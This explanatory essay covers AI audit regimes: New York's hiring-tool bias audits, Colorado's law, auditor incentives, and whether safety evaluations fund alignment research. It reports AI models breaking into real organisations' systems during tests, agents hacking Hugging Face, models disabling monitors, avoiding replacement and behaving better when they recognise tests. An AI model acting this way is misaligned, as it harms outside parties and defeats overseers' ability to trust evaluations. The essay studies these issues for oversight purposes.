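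New York City's law covers tools that score, rank or sort candidates for a job or a promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer must also publish information about the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

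### The impact ratio

The audit consists mainly of one calculation. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group that does best:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

The hiring tool in the first section selected 30% of men and 20% of women, so the impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.67. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for race, and for race and sex combined.

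American regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The hiring tool's ratio is 0.67. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish that ratio and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The city was counting instead on bad publicity, the fear of lawsuits and candidates' freedom to apply elsewhere.

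The impact ratio is easy to calculate, and anyone with the data can check it. It doesn't cover age or disability, which the law leaves out. It can also miss bias in how an employer uses the scores. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, and most of them are men, the audit will not show that disparity.

### What the audits found

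In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. They found that 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

The audits therefore find differences that a careful employer would want to investigate. But a single low ratio is weak evidence of discrimination, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, some for small groups, and a few may be low by chance.

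Good results are also hard to trust, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 250 of 1,000 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.83. Another 400 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them, the rate for women would be 250 out of 1,400, or 18%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If the tool selected all 400 women, the ratio would be 1.55.

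Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, but that case is unlikely because the missing applicants won't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits contained almost no information about the tool. An auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same software, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions. When there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data, as happened in 16% of the reports. In some cases the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, which will give every group a similar result however biased the tool is.

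One auditor also stated whether each tool had "passed", even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

### Why a missing audit can be legal

Few employers publish audits. In late 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to search for audits and notices as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices among 391 employers. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time had published only 14 audits.

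These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some might not use hiring software, might not know about the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. Others might have posted the audit where the students did not look, or sent notices directly to applicants. Some might have an audit but have decided not to publish it, which would be a violation.

An employer may also have decided that the law does not apply. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. A tool meets that test under the city's rules if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies using identical software could therefore have different duties if one tells its recruiters to give the score slightly less weight. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said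 the law did not apply. One avoided the audit by not using its tools for New York jobs.

The researchers call it "null compliance" when an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. They could not calculate how many employers were violating the law, because nobody outside the companies knew how many employers it covered.

The published audits may also be more favorable than the unpublished ones. In the 2023 search, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues (*Auditing Work*, 2024) that many tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for audits and then not published them. One employer took down an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The researchers don't know why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

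A company could save money by hiding a bad audit result, so its lawyer might well advise against publishing it. The largest fine for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If the company has a 2% chance of paying a full year of fines, the expected cost is about $11,000. If publishing the audit makes a $5 million discrimination lawsuit one percentage point more likely, the expected cost is $50,000.

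An unpublished audit can still do some good, because the employer may fix or replace the tool after seeing the result. But there is no public record of how often this happens.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports the results, which were published in December 2025. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

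The city relied on complaints, but job applicants had little chance of knowing when to complain. Those who tried might not have got through. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and operators misdirected 75% of them. City officials also had not consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools. Better enforcement could increase demand for audits, since DLA Piper tells employers not to assume that their software vendor's audit is good enough. The firm also suggests having outside lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege.

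Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive where employers would have to file every audit. Employers can now replace last year's results with new ones at the same web address. An archive would be cheap and would make missing audits easier to notice. It wouldn't settle which employers the law covers, so the city would also need a clearer definition or the power to inspect the software.

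### How Colorado dropped its testing rules

Colorado planned to go much further than New York. Its 2024 AI Act covered decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters, and would have required risk management and impact assessments. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the Act. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, weeks before the original was due to start, so the 2024 Act never took effect.

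The replacement applies from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The full text, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), contains no duty to test a system, audit it for bias or assess its impact. It mostly requires documents and procedures:

- **Developers** must tell business customers what the system is for, what kinds of data they trained it on, and its known risks and limits.
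- **Companies using the system** must tell people about it in advance. If the decision goes against someone, they must explain the system's role within 30 days.
- **People affected** can ask for corrections to false personal data and, where "commercially reasonable", for a human to reconsider the decision.

The word "known" weakens the developer's duty to disclose. A developer that tests its hiring tool and finds a ratio of 0.67 has to disclose the problem, but it would have nothing to disclose if it had never run the test.

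Enforcement may also be light. Only the attorney general can enforce the new rules, and companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation if it can be corrected. Legislators budgeted $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time job.

Colorado companies still have a reason to test, because ordinary discrimination law applies to decisions made with AI, and following the new law is no defence against a discrimination claim. Courts will divide the blame between the AI's developer and the company using it, and a contract generally cannot make one pay for the other's discrimination. Test records could help either company show that the other was at fault.

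The new approach helps individuals directly, but individual reviews are a poor way to find bias. A rejected applicant gets an explanation and perhaps a second review, which may be more useful than a table of ratios on an employer's website. However, a woman rejected by the hiring tool cannot tell that it selects women at two thirds the rate of men, and the recruiter who reviews her case may not know either.

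Businesses think even the lighter rules go too far. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply, and criticised the state for publishing no cost estimate. The attorney general's office had said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

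California's rules on automated decisions begin on the same day and may lead to more testing. Businesses generally have to let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes an exception for software used only to assess how well someone could do a job, provided it works and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer using this exception will need some evidence that its software meets those conditions. But the rules apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making, so many hiring tools fall outside them.

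### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Employers in New York choose and pay their own auditors. When the Indian state of Gujarat required factories to have their pollution measured, the factories also chose and paid their auditors, which gave the auditors a reason to report low readings. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

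They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers and the state regulator made several changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
3. They sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

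Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution. Repeat measurements showed that the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limits.

The factories under the new system also polluted about 0.2 standard deviations less on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of penalties from the regulator. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015.

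Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that they already knew how to measure pollution and that the old system discouraged them from reporting it. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced the first three together.

The changes support one another. Suppose an auditor expects $100,000 in future fees from a client if it writes a lenient report, and nothing if it writes an honest one. The regulator repeats 20% of audits, and an auditor caught being lenient loses $300,000 of other work. The expected cost of leniency is $60,000, which is less than the $100,000 gain. If the regulator assigns auditors at random, a lenient report no longer wins those fees, so the same checks are enough to make honesty the better choice.

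### Does the Gujarat result apply to AI?

AI auditors have the same conflict of interest. Bias audits are similar enough to pollution audits that New York could copy most of the Gujarat system. There are many employers and several auditors, and a second auditor with the same data should get the same impact ratio. The city could collect a fee from each employer, assign the auditors and repeat one audit in ten.

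Making bias audits more honest would not necessarily make hiring fairer. Gujarat's factories had to stay below a legal pollution limit, and the regulator could punish those that exceeded it. New York's Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an honest report of 0.67 has no direct consequence under the law.

Audits of the most capable models differ more from pollution audits. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading with standard equipment, but there is no standard instrument for measuring whether a model would deceive its users. Two competent, honest teams might use different methods and reach different conclusions. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

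There are far fewer AI developers and qualified evaluators than factories and auditors in Gujarat. If only three groups can test for biological weapons risks, random assignment makes little difference to who does the work. A developer would also worry about giving confidential information to a group it did not choose. Paying evaluators from a central fund is easier to copy, because it works with any number of companies.

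### Four levels of assurance

Outside checks on leading developers are still fairly informal. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments rely on public information and products. When a developer does grant deeper access, it usually negotiates a separate contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Access may also be short. Evaluators of OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had two to three weeks. Evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill also have reason to worry about losing future access.

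Two assessments can therefore both be called "independent" even though one deserves much more trust. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Who should use it |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Findings mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Frontier developers in general, as a starting point |
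| AAL-2 | Findings about risks across the company, with more confidential evidence and less reliance on its statements | The most advanced developers, in the near term |
| AAL-3 | Findings that rest on fewer assumptions and cover a wider range of systems and procedures | Nobody yet, because the methods are not ready |
| AAL-4 | Findings strong enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Nobody yet, because the methods are not ready |

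Suppose a developer says it monitors every internal use of its new model for signs of sabotage. At AAL-1, an auditor might read a description of the monitoring and test the model. At AAL-2, the auditor might also examine the logs and interview the engineers. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that the company had not forged the logs or kept an unmonitored copy of the model on other computers. This is much harder because it requires uncovering things the company may be hiding.

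The levels measure how much confidence an audit deserves, so a high level does not mean the developer is safe. An AAL-2 audit could conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible. Buyers and insurers would need to look at both the level and the findings, but a developer could easily advertise the level alone.

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues covers misuse, unintended behaviour, the security of models and data, and social harms such as addiction. They also want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. New York's annual audits have no such rule, so an employer can update its hiring tool the day after an audit and keep the old results on its website for the rest of the year.

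### Who else could pay the auditor?

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to developers paying their own auditors. In the meantime, they recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts that make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want a waiting period before people move between auditing and the AI industry. These rules would be fairly easy to introduce, but a developer could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

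Each developer could pay a fixed amount every year into a central fund run by a public body, which would hire the evaluators. A developer then could not punish a critical evaluator by withholding its fee. The public body would need enough expertise to choose evaluators well, and developers might lobby it to choose lenient ones.

Governments could also pay for evaluations out of taxes, as the European Commission can when it appoints its own experts. The evaluators would then have little financial reason to please developers, but their budget would depend on politicians. Taxpayers would also cover a cost that arguably belongs to the companies creating the risk.

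Insurers and investors have money at stake, so they have some reason to want accurate audits. But each would prefer someone else to pay for them. Credit rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. Around 1970 they began charging the companies they rated instead, partly because investors could easily share ratings without paying. Insurers also have little interest in damage above the limits of their policies.

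A central fund seems the best option for the most capable models, because developers would still pay for audits but no longer control who gets paid. Ordinary business software includes thousands of products, so a public body would struggle to manage every audit. It might do better to let companies hire their own auditors and repeat a random sample of the audits itself.

### Can anyone stop audits from becoming box-ticking?

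New York's record supports the prediction that compulsory audits will become a formality. The law created a market for auditors, but many employers concluded that it did not apply to them, and some that complied published results based on invented data. An auditor who asks difficult questions costs more than one who only fills in the required table, but the law treats their reports alike.

Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. It inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States and can fine them or ban them from auditing those companies.

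Some evidence suggests that such inspections help. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compares accountancy firms that the PCAOB could inspect with firms in countries that did not allow its inspections. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls. The threat of inspection seems to have made auditors more willing to report problems.

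Inspections do not catch every bad audit in time. In May 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, charged the accountancy firm BF Borgers with failing to follow auditing standards in work used in more than 1,500 company filings. It said that staff had copied paperwork from earlier audits, changed the dates and recorded meetings that never took place. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and to stop auditing listed companies. The filings dated from January 2021 to June 2023, so investors had relied on faulty audits for years, even though an official body oversaw the profession.

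Accreditation is meant to keep bad auditors out before they do harm. Brundage and colleagues suggest several grades of accreditation, with separate endorsements for specialist subjects, so a group might qualify to test a model's hacking ability but not its knowledge of biology. This would help a regulator or a small company that cannot judge an evaluator's skill.

But accreditors first have to agree on what a good auditor does. Groves, who worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in New York's audits. They found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors. A qualification would not give auditors that data, and without it even a well-trained auditor has to guess.

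The institute's later report, *Going pro*, considers whether AI assurance should become a profession. Accountancy and medicine each have shared training, codes of conduct and bodies that can expel members for bad work. In AI assurance, a professional body could make quality more consistent and give auditors some support when a client asks for a softer report. But setting entry rules too early might favour people who are good at reviewing procedures, because that work already has established qualifications. It might also exclude researchers who are better at finding dangerous behaviour.

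There is also little evidence about which methods find the most problems. Kim and colleagues give assessors a table of good practice for each stage of building an AI system, so that different assessors look for the same things. They do not claim to have shown that good practice leads to better results, and they say that showing this would require long studies across many fields. Until then, an accreditor can check whether auditors follow an agreed method but has no way to check whether the method works.

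Regulators can also keep audits useful by changing what auditors look for. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures, adjust the scope when they discover something new, and keep companies from training models to pass the tests. New York's rules require auditors to use the impact ratio, which makes results easy to compare but doesn't measure newer problems, such as a chatbot that gives different interview advice to men and women.

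Giving auditors more freedom also has drawbacks. Companies can't plan for a test that changes every few months, and a lenient auditor can choose easy tests. Regulators could require a small set of fixed measures, so that people can compare companies from one year to the next, and let auditors decide how to spend the rest of their time. Regulators would still need to repeat some audits to find out how well auditors had used that time.

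## Does any of this demand pay for alignment research?

Even an honest, well-paid, randomly assigned auditor needs a method that works. A bias audit mostly requires simple division, but nobody has a reliable way to test whether a model would deceive the people running it, and developing one is alignment research. Companies that have to show their models are safe might therefore pay for this research, or buy something cheaper that satisfies whoever requires the evidence.

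### What each pressure pays for

In the table below, "documented" means a named organisation has bought or done the work under that pressure. "Plausible" means companies have a reason to pay, but the link to spending is unclear. "Not required" means the main rules or terms don't require the work.

| Pressure | Documentation | Process certification | Testing | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
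| High-risk rules | Plausible now, compulsory from December 2027 | Plausible, though most providers need no outside certificate | Plausible now, compulsory from December 2027 | Not required |
| Frontier-model laws | Documented: safety frameworks | Plausible: Illinois's audits from 2028 | Documented, but much of it began before the laws | Documented on a small scale: an EU contract with METR |
| Liability | Plausible: records for use in court | Plausible | Plausible: bias tests of hiring tools | Plausible: work on sycophancy |
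| Insurance | Documented: AIUC-1 | Documented: AIUC-1 | Documented: tests of ElevenLabs' agents | Not required |
| Procurement | Documented: system cards for federal agencies | Documented: ISO/IEC 42001 | Documented: tests of police facial recognition | Not required |

The only documented payment for alignment research comes from a regulator. The European AI Office pays METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, for help with methods of assessing loss of control. METR describes the contract as a small part of its income. The AI Office has to judge developers' risk assessments, so it has a direct use for better methods. But this work is close to ordinary testing, and the contract would be a weaker example under a stricter definition of research.

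Developers also employ their own alignment researchers. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer employs these researchers because of regulation, because customers want a reliable product, or because managers worry about what they are building.

### The tests for loss of control came before the laws

The duty to assess loss of control is the legal requirement most likely to create demand for alignment research. The Code of Practice requires this assessment for every model with systemic risk, and California counts a model's evasion of human control as a catastrophic risk. A developer can't meet this duty with a risk register alone, because it also has to find out how the model behaves.

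In a typical test, testers give a model a task and an opportunity to cheat. They might ask an agent to speed up a program while a monitor blocks the quickest route, then watch whether the agent disables the monitor and whether it admits doing so. In other tests, they look for hidden abilities, attempts to avoid replacement, or the ability to spread to other computers. Both developers and outside groups such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute run such tests.

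Outside groups also test the safeguards. METR's *Updates* page records that one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Later that year, employees of METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

Much of this work is older than the laws. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The EU adopted the AI Act more than a year later. Apollo published its first large study of scheming by leading models in December 2024, before the Code was finished.

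Companies' own policies also came first. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether Anthropic's models might take harmful actions on their own initiative. They describe the report as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote itself. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) the same day. Anthropic had given METR both the full and the redacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what was redacted.

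Meta's behaviour also suggests that the Code is not the main reason for this testing. Meta refused to sign the Code but joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR looked at the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might start operating outside human control.

The laws may still matter, because a voluntary test is easy to drop. A developer that falls behind a competitor might cancel a three-week exercise that nobody outside knows about. Cancelling would be harder if the developer had described the exercise in its framework or in a report to the AI Office. Meta has to comply with the Act whether or not it signs the Code, and California's law had been in force for six weeks when METR's assessment period began.

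Accidents have probably affected developers more directly. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

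In this case, preparing for outside scrutiny revealed a failure before the outsiders had seen the relevant transcripts. But testing also carries risks. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. If more companies buy tests from suppliers that are careless about containment, such accidents could become more common.

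### Who pays the evaluators?

METR says it is funded by donations. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, roughly five times the £11 million that the British government has set aside for new assurance methods. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. The second policy seems to be a change, because METR's founder Beth Barnes, posting as elizabethbarnes, had earlier said METR was open to such donations if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers.

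METR does accept free use of the companies' models, for research as well as evaluations. Barnes lists this among METR's conflicting incentives. Free access is worth a lot to a group that runs large numbers of tests, and a developer could withdraw it after a critical report, though doing so would look bad.

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of DSIT. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of about £15 million whose backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Some developers therefore fund alignment research outside their own companies, but they do so voluntarily. Apollo Research began in 2023 as a donor-funded project hosted by the charity Rethink Priorities.

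Epoch AI, which measures the progress of AI models, also relies mainly on donors. The largest recent grant it lists is $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. OpenAI has paid Epoch to produce the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Epoch did not disclose OpenAI's funding publicly until December 2024, after mathematicians had contributed problems. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind has also paid outside evaluators.

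Donors and taxpayers therefore pay for much of the outside work on loss of control, while developers mostly provide access. If regulation makes developers give access to groups that someone else funds, it can support research even though that support doesn't appear in any compliance budget.

Social ties, as well as funding, can threaten an evaluator's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

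The point about authority is hard to answer, because METR is not a regulator and cannot order anyone to do anything. The point about friendship is also serious. Illinois bars its auditors from having a financial interest in the developer beyond their fee, and METR takes no fee, but the rule does not cover social ties. The best evidence in METR's favour is what it has published about Anthropic.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

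In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". The report also covered an unreleased model that Anthropic has no plans to sell.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models it covers probably can't do much in secret, that harm from their known faults is likely to be small, and that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It adds that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of the remaining kinds of misalignment.

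A simplified version of the argument multiplies three probabilities:

risk = M × C × F

M is the chance that a model has dangerous aims that nobody has noticed. C is the chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe. F is the chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. If M is 5%, C is 2% and F is 20%, the risk is their product, 0.02%.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or Anthropic's efforts to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

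The reviewers accepted a low value for C in the formula but had doubts about M and F. If a sceptic raises M to 50% and F to 80% while C stays at 2%, the risk is 0.8%. If the next generation of models raises C to 50%, the sceptic's estimate rises to 20%, while someone who trusts Anthropic's values for M and F gets only 0.5%. The disagreement makes little practical difference while models are weak, but it could matter a great deal when they are stronger.

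C may also rise quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. A conclusion that depends on models having limited capabilities might therefore need replacing within months.

The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the evidence they were given supported the conclusion, but could not collect more. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

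Even with this limited access, the reviewers saw examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer, insurer or regulator with only the published report would have formed too favourable a view of it.

Anthropic's terms became more generous later in October. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), in a Japanese news article, reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also gave up its veto over METR's risk analysis but kept the right to redact confidential information. When METR published its findings on the speed of Anthropic's research the following month, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid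 helping other developers move faster.

METR had reported in its pilot assessment of four companies earlier in the year that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, with a few noted exceptions. More access since then seems to have given METR evidence that is more useful and harder to publish. METR can now reach better-informed conclusions, but outsiders have to take more of them on trust.

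METR has also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. METR (2026) concluded in May that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. METR would probably not have published these findings if it only wanted to please its host.

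### What research would close the gap?

To be more confident about M, the reviewers would need to know the sensitivity of Anthropic's tests, which is how often they catch a misaligned model. METR (2026) had raised the same problem in March, in a review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since a model may behave well because it recognises a test.

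Sensitivity determines how much a clean result is worth. Let p be the chance, before testing, that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and s the chance that the test would catch it. If the test never raises a false alarm, the chance that remains after a clean result is:

p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 5%. If the test catches 80% of hidden goals, a clean result reduces the chance to about 1%. If it catches only 20%, the chance is still about 4%, so the test has shown very little.

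Researchers can estimate s by planting hidden goals in models and counting how many a team finds, but this is slow. Even if a team finds the goal in all 20 models it tests, the true rate of missed goals could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Planted goals may also be easier to find than goals that arise by accident in ordinary training.

Evaluation awareness makes the estimate less reliable, because a model might hide its goal only when it thinks someone is testing it. In a study published in September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI trained models to avoid covert misbehaviour, and one model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made the models more likely to notice that they were being tested, and noticing made them behave better. The researchers therefore could not be sure how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

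Anthropic's report lists evaluation awareness among its limitations, along with the possibilities that models have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The report supports its claim about severe hidden misalignment with four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment. Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they fail for different reasons. But if models have been recognising tests for years, the earlier experience and the current assessment could both be misleading for the same reason.

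Other research would help with C and F. Better ways of drawing out a model's full abilities would show whether it was underperforming on purpose, and more attacks on monitoring systems would show how often a capable model could get past them. All this work would produce methods that other developers could use, which makes it more valuable to society than a longer report on one model, but also makes it harder to get any one company to pay for it.

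### How demand could reach research

Rules that refer to the "state of the art" become stricter as research advances. The Code, for example, requires signatories to use methods at the forefront of research. Suppose the best published test finds 60% of planted hidden goals, and then a university group publishes one that finds 90%. A developer that kept the old test would have to explain why to the AI Office, so it would probably pay its engineers to adopt the new one and check that it worked on the latest model. That checking is a kind of research, because methods that work on one model often need changes for another.

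The rule also gives a developer that is ahead a reason to publish. If it has already spent $10 million building a better test, it gains little by keeping the test secret from regulators. Once the test is public, competitors may have to spend money adopting it, while the developer already complies. This incentive could be quite strong in an industry where a few months' lead is very valuable.

Auditors need better methods too. METR could give only a qualified opinion of Anthropic's report because the evidence didn't justify more. If a law had required an unqualified opinion before release, Anthropic would have had to improve its evidence, find a less demanding auditor or delay the model. If regulators had also excluded lenient auditors, paying for research might have been the cheapest option. The case for compulsory audits as a source of research money therefore depends on whether regulators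 can exclude lenient auditors.

Outside investigations can also contribute to research directly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because developers' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra, who works with METR, wants investigators to form hypotheses about risk, look for evidence and publish as much of it as possible. METR tried to do this when it investigated the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. It published an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code.

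Cotra argues that publishing the evidence would help competitors copy useful safeguards, let outside scientists take part in setting standards, and make it easier to spot evaluators who are too friendly. Researchers at AI companies already study each other's risk reports, but Cotra says these are rarely detailed enough to be as useful as they could be. A rule requiring more detail would create some paperwork for developers, but researchers would benefit from it.

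Regulators could pursue the same aim with a fairly small change. The Code already asks developers to submit test results and random samples from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office could also ask for an estimate of s and an explanation of how the developer obtained it. A developer couldn't give an honest estimate without doing or buying research on its own tests. At first, many developers would probably answer "unknown", but a regulator could then compare companies and ask which were trying to find out.

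### Why the money may stop short

Regulators and auditors check a developer against a framework that the developer itself writes. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate "frontier compliance framework", which it published in December 2025 to meet California's law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework is the weaker of the two and makes no binding commitments about the internal use of models. Dario Amodei defended both the framework and recent changes to the policy as necessary for flexibility.

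Amodei's defence is reasonable in a field that changes this fast, because a company that writes a detailed promise into a legal document may have to keep that promise after it stops making sense. But the same risk gives companies good reason to put their more ambitious commitments where regulators can't enforce them. Illinois will require large developers to cover the risk that internal models get around human oversight, so compliance frameworks may have to become stronger there by 2028.

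The most informative evidence may also come from disclosures the law does not require. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says Anthropic disclosed much that it did not have to, including that agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and that a production training run directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. Researchers can learn from such mistakes. But The Next Web's headline about the missing bioweapon filters also came from Anthropic's report, and another company's lawyers might conclude that a shorter report would be safer.

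METR's criticism had no direct financial consequence either. No law required Anthropic to satisfy METR before continuing to use or sell its models. The risk of a large fine would give a developer a financial reason to fund alignment research, but perhaps not a strong enough one. To pay for itself by avoiding the fine alone, a €20 million research programme would have to make the €600 million fine in the earlier EU example at least 3.3 percentage points less likely. If a €1 million set of standard tests satisfied the AI Office equally well, the developer would buy the tests instead.

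Competitors can benefit from the research without paying for it. Suppose a method for detecting hidden goals costs $30 million to develop and would save each of five developers $10 million in expected losses. Together they would save $50 million, so the research is worth doing. But a developer that paid for it alone would lose $20 million, and each would rather wait for another to pay. If each put $6 million into a common fund, they would all gain. Regulators could require such a fund, but none of the frontier-model laws described here does.

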